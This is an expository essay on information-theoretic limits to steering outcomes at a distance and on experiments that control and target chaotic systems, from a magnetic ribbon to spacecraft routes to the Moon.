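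The loss at each step is the term D(M₀ given M₁). It is zero if the sender's output can be recovered exactly from the later state, so a network that delivers code without errors loses nothing. In the doubling map, the actor who knew the starting value also lost nothing, and all ten bits of her push remained after thirty steps.

The result is older than Wentworth's post. A commenter recognized it from a standard information theory textbook, which relates it to the second law of thermodynamics. If the reference distribution is uniform at every step, losing bits is the same as gaining entropy, as when a tidied room gradually becomes messy again.

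The same commenter pointed out that the stages must come in causal order. Suppose a heater warms a room, and an inaccurate thermometer on the wall measures the temperature. If we treated the reading as a stage between the heater and the room, we would wrongly conclude that the heater controls the room no better than it controls the reading. Each stage has to include everything through which the sender affects later stages.

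### An hour of key presses

Another reader checked his understanding of the theorem with an online video game that accepts 10,000 yes-or-no inputs a second. A player has one hour, or 36 million inputs, to make something absurd happen, such as every character dropping dead at the same moment. By the theorem, anything she can bring about for certain would have a chance of at least 1 in 2^36,000,000 if the keys were pressed at random. Counting gives the same bound, because random key presses match hers exactly with that probability, and when they do, the game responds in the same way.

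This bound still allows large effects. Suppose the game has 10,000 characters and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying in a given second, independently of the others. Making them all die in that second would take at least about 100,000 bits, or ten seconds of key presses, and there may be no sequence of keys that does it.

The bound does rule out detailed control over something much larger than the input. Suppose the game's landscape has 100 million tiles, and after an hour of random play each tile is equally likely to be black or white, independently of the others. If someone hands the player a picture at the start, her chance of making the landscape match it is at most 1 in 2^64,000,000, however cleverly she plays.

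The theorem can look wrong when the input sets off a second optimizer, and one commenter proposed a case of roughly this kind. Take a number from 1 to 128, all equally likely, and a machine that divides numbers up to 64 by four and higher numbers by two, rounding up. Now add a device that halves every number before it enters the machine. The device cuts 128 possibilities to 64, which is one bit. Its effect on the final number is also one bit, because that number always falls between 1 and 16 with the device and does so half the time without it. The effect can seem larger because the machine now always divides by four.

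The superintelligence corresponds to the machine. It does nearly all the rearranging, but the server that can run it exists whether or not the sender types anything. Wentworth explained that he was counting only the optimization the optimizer itself performs, not any that the rest of the environment might add.

### Choosing the goal

Wentworth agreed with the commenter about the server, but added that the sender would need to send more bits to choose what the superintelligence aims at. Without them, she can only steer the world to a state that it was already "fairly likely" to reach, meaning that the state had at least one chance in 2¹²⁰⁰.

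Suppose only one message works, and it always starts a process with the same goal. The sender can send it or not, so she chooses between two futures, which is one bit of choice. Her score of 1,200 bits measures how rarely a random typist would start the process.

Now suppose the code also contains a line of 20 binary digits that specifies the goal the process pursues. The sender can then choose among about a million futures. Each future may be extraordinarily detailed, but the process supplies the detail. If she wants a future that isn't among the million, she needs a longer line.

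In other respects the message is much more like the letter than the match. One wrong character in the code might have kept the process from starting, but once it is running, it can correct for disturbances, as the friend did when she took the bus. The sender has to know which code works and that the server will run it. She doesn't have to foresee the next hundred years, because the process can observe events as they happen. But if she doesn't know what goal the code contains, she is like the man in the alley, able to predict that the world will change but not how.

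### Compared with what?

These figures all assume that the alternative to the sender is a random typist. One commenter objected that no video game presses random keys when the player walks away. If the reference is instead an untouched keyboard, every key press has zero probability, so a single deliberate press makes the divergence infinite. The theorem still holds, but its upper bound is then infinite and excludes nothing. Random key presses make the bound finite, but the commenter thought the result was then trivial because it follows from simple counting.

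Finite references can also give very different scores. If the reference is an untouched keyboard that registers a stray press once in a million inputs, a player who presses 1,000 keys in her hour scores about 20,000 bits. The same hour scores 36 million bits when the reference is random typing.

Another reader thought the choice of reference was outside the scope of Wentworth's work, and compared it to the question of where the probabilities in statistical mechanics come from. Wentworth agreed. His post had suggested several candidates, including an untrained neural network and the first outputs a search procedure tries. Someone in the comments suggested a player who acts on instinct, perhaps modelled on the statistics of ordinary play.

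A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons. One brings about the best possible world by the presser's standards, and the other produces a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but if we count every possible world equally, Yudkowsky's measure gives pressing the first button an enormous score. If we instead compare with someone who presses one of the two at random, either press scores one bit.

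The server message is a button of this kind. We can compare the remade world with all the worlds there might have been, or with the worlds that other messages would have produced. The second comparison is better for judging what the sender steered, because she chose only the message. The theorem also covers only this comparison, because it requires the actual and reference distributions to pass through the same server and the same laws of physics.

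### Why small objects can carry many bits

The proof does not depend on mass, energy or size. Bits measure the number of alternatives, and a tiny object can have a great many distinguishable forms. A commenter on *Optimization at a Distance* pointed out that viruses have large consequences even though they are small enough to resemble the microscopic bumps that usually average out. Wentworth agreed that physical size is an imperfect guide to how small an interaction is.

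A coronavirus genome has about 30,000 letters of four kinds, so it can hold about 60,000 bits. Infected cells copy the sequence almost exactly, so a change to one letter can still be present a thousand infections later. By contrast, nobody could recover an air molecule's exact path after a few collisions. A large effect can also involve very few bits. For example, a switch with only two positions may set off a demolition charge that brings down a 10,000-tonne tower.

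### What one observed bit can unlock

So far the sender has acted without observing anything. Wentworth later conjectured that each observed bit allows at most one more bit of optimization.

For this question he measured optimization differently. The actor receives a goal picked at random and chooses her action after seeing an observation. Her bits of optimization are the amount of information an onlooker could get about the goal from the outcome, if she acts to maximize that information. Information theorists call this quantity the capacity of a communication channel. It measures how many futures the actor can choose among, and it defines its own reference distribution, the mixture of outcomes over all the goals she might have received.

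In Wentworth's first example, the action, the observation and the outcome are each one binary digit. The observed digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the outcome is 0 if the action matches it and 1 if it doesn't (XOR). An actor who can't see the observed digit has 0 bits of optimization, as with the long list whose sum is odd or even. An actor who can see it has 1 bit, because she can copy it to get 0 or reverse it to get 1.

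In a Gaussian channel, noise that follows a bell curve adds to the sender's signal. Merhav (2020), in *On Error Exponents of Encoder-Assisted Communication Systems*, reports a proof by Amos Lapidoth and Gian Marti that if a helper sees the noise in advance and describes it to the sender using R bits per symbol, the capacity always rises by exactly R. With a signal three times as powerful as the noise, the unaided capacity is ½ log₂(1 + 3), or 1 bit per symbol, and one bit of help per symbol raises it to 2. Lapidoth and Marti's method uses all the help to describe a very small part of the noise very precisely.

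However, Wentworth built on a reader's attempted counterexamples and found that the conjecture is false in general. Suppose a lock has a random password of 50 binary digits. The actor submits a guess at the password together with a message of a million binary digits. If the guess is right, the message becomes the outcome, and otherwise the outcome is 0. Without the password, her guess has a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance of being right, so on average she has about a billionth of a bit of control. Observing the 50-bit password raises her control to about a million bits.

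This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd's bound, which allows a controller at most one extra bit of entropy reduction for each bit it observes. The bound concerns how narrow the outcome is, and the locked channel's outcome is already very narrow without the password because it is nearly always 0.

Observing even one bit can greatly increase an actor's control over an outcome. In another example from the discussion, a coin toss determines whether the actor's 1,000-digit number must be odd or even. If the number meets that requirement, the outcome equals the number; otherwise it is 0. An actor who can't see the coin loses about half her messages and has roughly 500 bits of control. Seeing the coin gives her about 999, and the gain grows without limit as the numbers get longer. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) therefore answers Wentworth's question with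 "arbitrarily many".

The actor's capacity when she sees a fair coin is still limited by her capacity when she can't see it, which we call C. Without seeing the coin, she can always act as though it landed heads, and she will be right half the time. If the receiver knew when she was right, she would keep half the capacity she would have if the coin always landed heads. The receiver's ignorance reduces this by at most one bit, because one bit is enough to specify whether her guess was right. So C is at least half the heads capacity, minus one bit, and the same holds for tails. The heads and tails capacities are therefore each at most 2C + 2. An actor who sees the coin can do no better than their average, so her capacity is also at most 2C + 2.

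If all combinations of k observed bits are equally likely, the same reasoning gives a ceiling of 2ᵏC + k + 1.5. The password example comes close to this ceiling because of the first term, 2ᵏC, which multiplies a billionth of a bit by 2⁵⁰. In the XOR example C is zero, so the whole gain must come from the other terms. Wentworth had guessed that observing one bit would at most roughly double the actor's bits, plus a small additional term.

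Someone who knows a short key can cause a large effect because somebody has already arranged the world to respond to that key. To see what such an arrangement requires, dr s modelled a world as a string of bits under reversible laws, which never destroy information. A lock in this world has to swap the message's bits with the target's, because copying over the target would erase what was there before. The simplest lock also uses up two specially prepared "fuel" bits each time it operates. It consists of three logic gates, each acting on three bits. In a world of a million bits, it takes 20 bits to give the address of one bit, so it takes 180 bits to describe a lock that moves only one bit into place.

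A reader objected that the count should include this background knowledge too. Someone who steals a top player's 40-bit login in an online game can do a lot with it, but only because she already knows how the game works. dr s agreed that the login and a full description of the rules together contain more bits than the thief gains, but doubted that this was a general law, because rules can have much shorter descriptions and a thief doesn't need the game's source code.

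### The assumption that observation breaks

Observation also seems to violate the theorem about distance. In the XOR example, an actor who wants the outcome to be 0 copies a digit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Taken alone, her outputs have the same even distribution as a random typist's, so she has 0 bits of optimization at her output. But she has 1 bit at the outcome, which distance appears to have added.

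The theorem assumes that a given output has the same consequences whether or not the optimizer is present, and that assumption fails here. When a random typist outputs a 1, the outcome is 0 half the time, but the actor outputs a 1 because the hidden digit is 1, so the outcome is always 0.

Including the observation in the first stage of the chain fixes this. Under random typing, the observation and the action form four equally likely pairs. The actor produces only the two matching pairs, which is 1 bit, so the outcome no longer has more bits than the first stage. The same correction works for the lock. Whatever the password is, a random typist has one chance in 2^1,000,050 of producing both the right guess and the actor's chosen message, so the actor puts in 1,000,050 bits. Because she knows the password, those bits are not lost at the lock. The video-game player is therefore still limited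 to 36 million bits even if she watches the screen for the whole hour, because random key presses are just as unlikely to match the keys she chooses in response.

Another remedy is to treat the actor's whole rule for responding to observations as her output. Claude Shannon used such rules to study noisy channels whose state is known to the sender but not the receiver. Lapidoth and Wang (2023), in *State-Dependent DMC with a Causal Helper*, call them "Shannon strategies". Wentworth used them too, calling them policies.

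Lapidoth and Wang also describe how much timing matters. They consider channels whose state changes at random before every use, independently of earlier states. If such a channel could carry some information when both ends knew its state, it can also carry some when only the sender gets help, even a single bit telling her whether the channel is in one particular state. But if she learns each state only after she has transmitted, the channel's capacity is no greater than with no help, even if the description she receives is perfect.

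## A chaotic magnetic ribbon held on a chosen orbit

With timely observations, someone can also steer a chaotic system using very small pushes, which physicists long thought impossible. Around 1950, the mathematician John von Neumann predicted that we would forecast all stable processes and control all unstable ones. In 1985 lectures, the physicist Freeman Dyson called this a mistake, arguing that a small disturbance can only turn one chaotic motion into another, never into a stable one. Dubé and Després (1999), in *The Control of Dynamical Systems*, quote both men and describe Dyson's view as the traditional wisdom until 1990.

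That year William Ditto, S. N. Rauseo and Mark Spano made a chaotically swaying metal ribbon repeat a motion they had chosen, and kept it doing so for more than two and a half days. They used a method that Ott, Grebogi and Yorke had proposed a few months earlier in *Controlling Chaos* (1990).

### The ribbon

*The control of chaos* (Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues, 2000) describes the apparatus. The ribbon was 100 mm long, 3 mm wide and 0.025 mm thick, and made of a material whose stiffness changes greatly with small changes in the surrounding magnetic field. The experimenters clamped the bottom 35 mm and left the rest free to sway. They used three coils at right angles to cancel the Earth's magnetic field, then applied a steady field of 0.112 oersted and an alternating field of 2.05 oersted at 0.85 Hz. At these settings the ribbon swayed chaotically. An optical sensor aimed near its base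 measured its position once per cycle of the alternating field.

If the ribbon repeated the same motion every cycle, each reading would equal the one before. The experimenters searched 2,350 readings for consecutive pairs that agreed to within 0.005 volts, the accuracy of the sensor. Each such pair showed where the ribbon had come close to this repeating motion. It never stayed there on its own, because any small deviation grew.

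The experimenters kept it there by changing only the steady part of the field. Boccaletti and colleagues give the largest change as 9% of the unperturbed value. If they mean 9% of the steady field, that is about 0.01 oersted, or 1/200 of the alternating field that drove the ribbon. With changes of this size, the ribbon repeated its motion for more than 200,000 cycles, about 64 hours. The experimenters also held it on a motion that repeats every two cycles, and switched between the two motions at will. Ditto and Spano (1993), in *Experimental techniques for exploiting chaos*, attribute the easy switching to chaos, since the ribbon remains sensitive to small changes while under control.

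### Orbits that are already there

The method works because a chaotic attractor typically contains infinitely many unstable periodic orbits. A periodic orbit repeats exactly, and it is unstable if small deviations from it grow. In the doubling map, for example, 1/3 goes to 2/3, then back to 1/3, and so on forever. An orbit that starts at 0.333 stays close to this pattern at first, but after ten steps it is at 0.992 instead of 1/3. Any starting number whose binary digits repeat gives a periodic orbit, so the map has periodic orbits of every length, and some periodic orbit passes as close as you like to any given point.

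A typical chaotic trajectory also eventually comes arbitrarily close to each of these orbits. Ott and colleagues therefore proposed choosing an orbit, waiting until the system comes near it, and then changing a parameter slightly so that the next state moves back towards it. They would measure each new state and calculate a new change for as long as they wanted the system to stay near the orbit.

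In a system like the ribbon, small deviations from the orbit shrink by themselves in one direction and grow in the other. Dubé and Després compare this to a ball bearing on a saddle, which rolls towards the middle from the front or back but falls off at the sides. Adjusting a single parameter is enough to keep the system near the orbit, because the controller only has to cancel the part of the deviation that grows. In the analogy, changing the parameter shifts the saddle a little, so that the ball's next position lies on the line that leads to the middle.

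Let u be the part of the deviation that grows, λ the factor by which it multiplies in each cycle, and g the distance the orbit moves in that direction per unit change in the parameter. The required change in the parameter is

δp = [λ/(λ − 1)] × (u/g)

If δp is larger than the permitted maximum, the controller does nothing and waits for a closer approach.

### Finding an orbit without equations

Nobody needed equations for the ribbon. All the numbers in the formula can come from a record of its past motion, even though the sensor measured only one quantity. A single reading does not determine the ribbon's state, because the ribbon can pass through the same position while moving left or right. But if we also know where it was a moment earlier, we can usually tell which way it is moving. Ott and colleagues used this idea in a general form called delay coordinates. If z(t) is the reading at time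 t, they replace the unknown full state with the list

[z(t), z(t − T), z(t − 2T), …]

where T is a fixed delay. The earlier readings depend on quantities that the sensor can't see, such as velocity, so different states usually produce different lists. To study the neighbourhood of one orbit, the list generally needs only as many readings as the system has dimensions.

Caltech lecture notes from 2000, also titled *Controlling Chaos*, explain how to get the rest. The experimenter searches the record for a state that nearly returns after n cycles but not sooner, which reveals an orbit of length n. Each time the system passes close to that orbit, the experimenter records how the deviation changes from one return to the next. A least-squares fit to these measurements gives λ and the two directions. Repeating the fit after a slight change in the parameter shows how far the orbit has moved, which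 gives g.

Just after the parameter changes, the list of delay coordinates mixes readings from before and after the change, so the formula needs an extra term for the previous change. One can measure the term's size by switching a small change on and off in alternate cycles.

### The method in one dimension

The logistic map is simple enough to work through by hand. It takes a number x between 0 and 1 and replaces it with

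r × x × (1 − x)

where r is the parameter we may adjust. At r = 3.9 the map is chaotic. Its fixed point, the value that maps to itself, is 1 − 1/r = 0.7436. The slope there is 2 − r = −1.9, so a small deviation changes sign at each step and becomes 1.9 times as large. Raising r by a small amount δr raises the next value by x(1 − x) × δr, which is 0.1907 δr at the fixed point. If x deviates from the fixed point by d, the next deviation is therefore about

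−1.9 d + 0.1907 δr

Setting this to zero gives δr = 9.97 d. The general formula gives the same answer, with λ = −1.9 and g = 0.0657.

Suppose x is 0.0015 above the fixed point. Without control, it would be 0.0029 below after one step and wandering over the whole attractor within about ten. Raising r by 0.015 for one step leaves x only 0.00002 below the fixed point. The next correction to r is 0.0002, so control needs only very small adjustments once the map is close to the orbit.

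If r may change by at most 0.02, control works only when x is within 0.02/9.97, or about 0.002, of the fixed point. The average wait depends on how often the map enters this window, which is 0.004 wide. If x were spread evenly over its range, from 0.095 to 0.975, it would land in the window about once in 220 steps. At r = 4, where an exact formula gives how often the map visits each value, x would land in a window of the same width around the fixed point about once in 340 steps. The average wait at r = 3.9 is therefore probably a few hundred steps. Individual waits follow an exponential distribution, so if the average is 300 steps, about one in twenty lasts more than 900.

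Halving the permitted change in r halves the window and doubles the average wait. In two dimensions the wait grows faster, because the state must also be fairly close to the orbit in the direction where deviations shrink. Ott and colleagues found that for small permitted changes δ the average wait is proportional to δ^(−γ), where

γ = 1 + ½ ln|λ| / ln(1/|μ|)

and μ is the factor by which deviations shrink in the stable direction. They tested this on the Hénon map, a standard chaotic system with two variables, using 128 random starting states. For the fixed point they held, γ is about 1.18, so halving the permitted change makes the wait about 2.3 times as long. The simulated waits followed this trend, with some scatter that they attributed to the attractor's intricate structure.

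### Noise and the size of the window

Suppose a random disturbance also shifts x at every step. Each correction removes the old deviation but not the new disturbance, so after each step x deviates by about the size of the latest disturbance. If no disturbance ever exceeds 0.002, control lasts indefinitely. A larger one pushes x out of the window, and x wanders again until it happens to return.

How long control lasts therefore depends strongly on the noise. If the disturbances follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.0005, about one in 16,000 exceeds 0.002, and the map spends around 98% of its time at the fixed point. If the standard deviation doubles to 0.001, one in 22 exceeds 0.002, and the map spends less than a tenth of its time there. At 0.004, most disturbances are larger than the window, so control rarely lasts more than a step or two. Ott and colleagues saw the same pattern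 in the Hénon map, which stayed near the chosen orbit except for occasional bursts that became rarer with less noise.

A controller can tolerate more noise if it is allowed to make larger changes. Dubé and Després also found that control was more robust when the controller kept correcting just outside the window, using most of the permitted change, rather than making no correction whenever the full one was too large.

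### Choosing another orbit

The ribbon does much better than the butterfly on the five questions. Its motion depends on the adjustments, since it is chaotic without them, and the experimenters chose the orbit before they began. We can also count the bits of optimization in the logistic map. Without control, x has perhaps one chance in 300 of being within 0.002 of the fixed point at a step chosen in advance, such as step 10,000. With control and little noise, it is almost certain to be there, which is about 8 bits.

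The controller can easily be switched to a different orbit. At r = 3.9 the logistic map also has an orbit that alternates between 0.3590 and 0.8974. To hold this orbit, the controller replaces the factor 9.97 with −4.78 near the lower value and 33.7 near the upper one. It stops correcting towards the fixed point, lets the map move away, and resumes correcting when the map comes near the new orbit. At r = 3.8, Dubé and Després held the map on orbits that repeat after 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7 steps, one after another, for 2,000 steps each. They never changed r by more than a thousandth of its value.

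Ott and colleagues argued that this makes chaos an advantage. At r = 3.2 the logistic map isn't chaotic and settles into alternating between two values. Changing r by 0.02 moves those values by less than 0.01, and no change that small gives it a different pattern. At r = 3.9, where the map is chaotic, changes of the same size can hold it in any of several quite different patterns.

But a controller making small adjustments can hold only orbits that the system already has. Suppose we want x to stay at 0.6. A value of x stays fixed only if r = 1/(1 − x), so r would have to fall by 1.4 to 2.5, which is 70 times the maximum permitted change. At that setting the map is no longer chaotic, and x goes to 0.6 without control. If r may vary only between 3.88 and 3.92, x can be held steady only at values from 0.7423 to 0.7449.

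Having infinitely many orbits to choose from does not remove this limit, because long orbits are harder to find in a record and usually harder to hold. In a 1991 experiment that Boccaletti and colleagues describe, E. R. Hunt held a chaotic electronic circuit on orbits that took more than 20 cycles to repeat. Short orbits needed adjustments of about 0.5%, but long ones needed about 10%, which was enough to distort the orbits.

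The number of available orbits also limits how much the operator can choose. Someone who can hold the ribbon on either of two orbits has one bit of choice, however closely the ribbon follows the chosen one. The controller supplies the rest of the precision, as the superintelligence did for the sender of the short message.

### Starting states and disturbances

The basin of attraction is nearly the whole attractor, because a trajectory from a randomly chosen starting state will, with probability one, eventually come close enough to the chosen orbit for control to take hold. The exceptions include states exactly on another periodic orbit, which would stay on that orbit forever, but in a real system the slightest noise would dislodge them. In two dimensions, the system can also enter the strip where the controller acts while still far from the chosen orbit. It usually leaves again, but Ott and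 colleagues warned that it may occasionally settle on the wrong orbit.

Once the ribbon is on its orbit, the controller corrects for small disturbances and recaptures the ribbon after large ones. The ribbon and controller together therefore fit Flint's definition of an optimizing system and, unlike the ball in the valley, are retargetable. Only the controller makes these corrections, so if it is switched off, the ribbon will not return to the orbit and stay there.

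### What the controller must know

In the doubling map, an actor who made a single push needed to know 40 binary digits of the starting value. The logistic map's controller needs to know much less because it measures x at every step. It uses only the position of the fixed point, the factor 9.97 and the latest reading.

None of these has to be very accurate. Any factor between about 4.7 and 15.2 makes small deviations shrink, so the factor can be off by half and control still works. If the controller's estimate of the fixed point is off by up to about 0.0007, the map settles slightly to one side of the true value and stays there. This is why the experimenters could use estimates from noisy data.

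Errors in timing matter much more. If a reading is wrong by 0.0001, a forecast from it will be wrong by about 0.0013 after four steps and 0.0025 after five, which is more than the width of the window on either side. A controller that acts on readings five steps old would therefore soon lose the orbit. The ribbon moved slowly enough to avoid this problem, because the computer calculated each correction in about a thousandth of a cycle. In some lasers the calculation can take longer than an oscillation. For fast systems, *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* derives corrections one or more cycles before the controller has to apply them, and demonstrates them on a simulated Hénon map.

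Pyragas (1992), in *Continuous control of chaos by self-controlling feedback*, pointed out that a controller that acts only once per cycle can't hold an orbit if deviations grow too much between corrections. He proposed pushing the system continuously, with a force

F(t) = K × [y(t − τ) − y(t)]

where y is the measured output, τ is the length of the chosen orbit and K is the strength of the feedback. On the orbit, the present output equals the output one period earlier, so the force vanishes. The operator doesn't need to know where the orbit is, only how long it takes to repeat, and a simple delay line can replace the computer. In simulations this held several chaotic systems on periodic orbits, but only for some values of K.

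Some chaotic systems can be made periodic without observing them. Azevedo and Rezende did this in an experiment on a magnetic crystal by adding a regular oscillation, about a ten-thousandth the size of the applied field's steady part, to that field. They scanned a wide band of frequencies to find ones that worked. This is open-loop control, and the operator gets whatever periodic motions the scan finds.

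But open-loop control doesn't always work. When researchers applied the method of Ott and colleagues to chaotically beating tissue from a rabbit's heart, they could trigger a beat early but could not delay one. Their stimuli were large enough to force a beat, so this was not control by tiny pushes. According to the Caltech notes, stimulating the tissue regularly at the expected interval did not make it beat periodically. The researchers had to time each stimulus from the beats they had just observed.

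### Many short corrections

The controller aims each correction in the logistic map only one step ahead. Suppose it brings x to within 0.00002 of the fixed point and then stops. The deviation grows by a factor of 1.9 at each step, so after about fifteen steps x could be almost anywhere on the attractor. The last correction still influences where x goes, but it no longer steers x toward a target.

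While control continues, by contrast, each correction soon stops having any noticeable influence. Suppose the controller skips one correction when x is 0.0005 from the fixed point. The deviation grows to about 0.00095, which is still inside the window, and the next correction removes it. A few steps later, x is almost exactly where it would have been without the skip. Small differences shrink under control, so the controlled motion has a negative Lyapunov exponent.

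Whether the ribbon experiment involved optimization at a distance depends on what we treat as the action. If it is each adjustment of the field, the experiment involved only some 200,000 separate acts of optimization at close range. But the experimenters also chose an orbit at the beginning, and that choice determined how the ribbon was moving almost three days later. If they had entered the settings for the two-cycle orbit instead, the ribbon would have been following that orbit. Hundreds of thousands of intermediate states lay between the choice and the result, so the choice meets Wentworth's condition that many layers separate an action from its target.

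The ribbon's own motion could not have carried the choice that far. The computer did that, as the friend did for the letter. The computer's memory conserved the choice, as the Telephone Theorem requires, and the computer applied the stored settings again in every cycle.

A chain of short corrections can therefore steer a system at a distance, but only if a controller can measure and adjust the system all the way. The experimenters could do this for a metal strip in a laboratory, where one sensor reading per cycle was enough. A person who pushes the atmosphere once cannot correct its course afterward, so the whole effect has to follow from that push.

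## Chaotic motion sent to a chosen point

The experimenters could not control the magnetic ribbon until it happened to swing close to the orbit they wanted. Boccaletti and colleagues warn that this wait can be unacceptably long, because a chaotic system visits some parts of its attractor only rarely. In 1990 Troy Shinbrot, working with Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, proposed shortening the wait by searching for a tiny push that would send the system to the desired place, which researchers call targeting. If tiny pushes can change where a system will be twenty steps later, one of them may take it there.

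Each correction to the ribbon was chosen only for its effect one cycle later, whereas a targeting push is chosen to bring the system to a target many steps later. In between, the chaotic motion itself carries the push's effect forward.

### Forward from the push, backward from the target

*Controlling Chaos, Targeting, and Transport* (Bollt, 1995) gives a simple example from Shinbrot's group, which uses the logistic map with r = 3.9. The variable x starts at 0.4, and the target is 0.8. The actor may set r anywhere between 3.8 and 4.0 for the first step, after which it returns to 3.9. Her choice puts x between 0.91 and 0.96 after the first step, between 0.15 and 0.31 after the second, and between 0.50 and 0.84 after the third. The last range includes 0.8, so some value of r must lead there. A standard root-finding method gives r = 3.83189. If she had kept r at 3.9, x would have been 0.698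 after the third step.

This is easy because the logistic map has only one variable, so the range of reachable values soon covers most of the attractor. In a system with two variables, changing one parameter gives only a line of reachable states, and even a very long line can miss a small target. The solution is to work backward from the target as well.

Macau and Grebogi (2008), in a handbook chapter on controlling chaos, describe the procedure. A computer starts with the short line of states that the available pushes can reach and follows it forward, step by step, as it stretches and folds. It also traces a small region around the target backward, step by step, to find the earlier states that lead into it. Differences that shrink forward in time grow backward in time, so this region stretches into a long, thin strip.

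Eventually the line and the strip cross. The crossing point lies on a path that starts at a point a push can reach and ends in the target region. The computer then repeatedly halves the part of the line that contains the crossing, until it has located the start of the path accurately enough. The push is the parameter change that moves the system to that starting point. Afterwards the parameter returns to its normal value, and the system follows the rest of the path by itself.

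### Twenty steps instead of a billion

If differences grow on average by a factor λ at each step, Bollt estimates that a small difference δ needs about

n ≈ −ln δ / ln λ

steps to become as large as the whole attractor, whose size we take as 1. This tells us how long the line of reachable states takes to stretch across the attractor. The same reasoning applies to the target region, except that going backward it grows by a factor of 1/μ, where μ is the factor by which differences shrink in forward time. For a line of length δ and a target of width ε, the whole journey therefore takes about

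n ≈ ln(1/δ) / ln λ + ln(1/ε) / ln(1/μ)

steps. Macau and Grebogi likewise report that the time typically grows with the logarithm of 1/ε. Without control, they say, the average wait for the system to reach the target by chance is typically about ε^(−D) steps. Here D is the dimension of the attractor near the target, which need not be a whole number.

Suppose differences double at each step in one direction and shrink to a quarter in another. A standard formula then gives D = 1 + ln 2/ln 4 = 1.5. If the line of reachable states and the target are both 0.001 across, the line needs 10 steps to stretch across the attractor and the target region needs 5, so the targeted journey takes 15 steps. The average wait for a chance arrival is about 32,000 steps. Narrowing the target to 0.000001 across adds only 5 steps to the targeted journey but lengthens the average wait to a billion steps.

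To reach the target this quickly, the actor must be very precise. An error doubles at each of the 15 steps, so to hit a target 0.001 wide she must place the system to within 0.001/2¹⁵, or about 3 parts in 100 million. Her pushes cover a range of 0.001, which contains about 32,000 intervals of that size, so she has 15 bits of choice. Without her, the system would have about one chance in 32,000 of being in the target region at a given step, so putting it there also takes 15 bits. Her push therefore contains just enough bits. Chaos spreads the push's effect over the whole attractor but adds no bits, as the theorem about distance requires.

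### Tests with and without noise

*Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories* (Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues, 1992) reported the first experimental test, again with a magnetic ribbon. According to Bollt, the ribbon typically took 500 cycles to reach a target without help, and an average of 20 with targeting. The experimenters built their model from a record of the ribbon's motion. The model needed only one variable, so the calculation was much like the one for the logistic map.

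The experiment had unavoidable noise, and the model was slightly wrong. Targeting can still work despite small errors of both kinds if the controller measures the system after every step and calculates a new push towards the same target. Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) also found that a simple version of the method, for systems almost fully described by one variable, works despite noise.

Targeting shortens the wait most in computer models, where the controller can know the equations exactly. In a model of the kicked double rotor, two hinged rods kicked at regular intervals, targeting moved the system from one chosen periodic point to another in as few as 12 kicks on average, compared with 10,000 or more without it. In *Higher-dimensional targeting* (1993), Kostelich, Grebogi and colleagues studied a mechanical system with four variables and an attractor of dimension 2.8. They reached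 a target 0.0001 across in an average of 35 steps, compared with roughly 10¹¹ without targeting. The formula for chance arrivals gives nearly the same figure, 10^11.2.

*Using chaos to target stationary states of flows* (1992) targeted states where a continuously moving system would stand still. In one case the system arrived in about 10 units of time instead of 10¹⁰. Speedups like this depend on low noise. If the random disturbance in a single step is larger than the target, the last step alone can make the system miss.

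Finding the path can also take a lot of computing. Bollt considered a 131-step path in the standard map, a common test system. Differences grew by a factor of only about 1.2 per step, but following every available alternative would still have required tracking about 10 billion points. The problem gets worse with more variables. Kostelich and colleagues therefore prepared a network of known paths to the target, so that the controller only had to get the system onto one of them.

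### Which targets are within reach

In the ribbon experiment, the operators could choose only among orbits that the ribbon already had. Targeting offers a much wider choice. *Targetability of chaotic sets with small parameter perturbations* (2010) proves that small parameter changes can steer a chaotic system to any state in some neighbourhood of its chaotic set, provided, roughly, that the changes and the system's own motion can together move the state in any direction. After reaching the target, the system moves on unless the target lies on an orbit that a controller can hold.

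Some places can't be reached with small pushes. Boccaletti and colleagues describe a system with two attractors, only one of which is desirable, and an intricate boundary between the starting states that lead to each. Without control, about half the starting states led to the desirable attractor. With a controller that could change a parameter by up to 0.01 from its normal value of 1.32, about 70% did. The other starting states were too far from the boundary for such small changes to matter. If we count only which attractor the system reaches, going from 50% to 70% is about 0.12 bits of optimization.

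### Spacecraft on chaotic routes

A spacecraft pulled by the Earth, Moon and Sun can move chaotically, and it carries little fuel. Engineers measure the fuel a manoeuvre needs by the change in velocity it must produce, in metres per second.

Ott (2006), in an encyclopedia article on controlling chaos, gives an early example. In 1982 NASA scientists wanted to visit the comet Giacobini–Zinner, due in 1985, but launching a new spacecraft would have been expensive. Instead they used ISEE-3, a probe from an earlier mission that was still in space with a little fuel left. They found a complicated path through the Earth–Moon system that ended with a pass very close to the Moon's surface, which flung the probe out towards the comet. In 1985 ISEE-3 became the first spacecraft to encounter a comet. Bollt calls the rendezvous otherwise impossible on the fuel available. The planners worked years before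 Shinbrot's group published its algorithm, so the mission supports the general idea but not that particular method.

In 1991 the Japanese spacecraft Hiten also lacked the fuel for the usual route to the Moon. Its new route came from Ed Belbruno, a former NASA mathematician who, according to Discover's *Gravity's Rim*, uses chaos theory to chart efficient paths through space. Bollt and Meiss (1995), in *Targeting chaotic orbits to the Moon through recurrence*, explain that Hiten first flew to a region where the pulls of the Earth and Sun balance. From there a small push was enough to send it to the Moon, where it needed almost no braking. The trip took about 4.4 months, whereas a conventional one takes a few days.

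Bollt and Meiss calculated a different route, using a simplified model of only the Earth, the Moon and a spacecraft of negligible mass. They began with a chaotic path that wandered from a high Earth orbit to the Moon in 10,710 steps, where each step was one passage through a chosen cross-section of the motion. Such a path often returns almost to an earlier point, making the loop in between unnecessary. They found these loops and replaced each with a short path that a tiny change of course could start. Removing six loops cut the journey to 58 steps.

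Bollt and Meiss's spacecraft needs 744.4 m/s to leave its Earth orbit and about 4.5 m/s to settle into an orbit around the Moon. In between, it makes a few course changes of at most 0.11 m/s each. Bollt and Meiss count four changes but allow fuel for six, which brings the total to 749.6 m/s. A conventional transfer between the same points needs 817.4 m/s at the start and 402.5 m/s of braking at the Moon, so the chaotic route needs 38% less in total. They estimate that the same rocket could carry 83% more payload. But the journey takes 2.05 years instead of 6.61 days, so they recommend it for freight and not for passengers.

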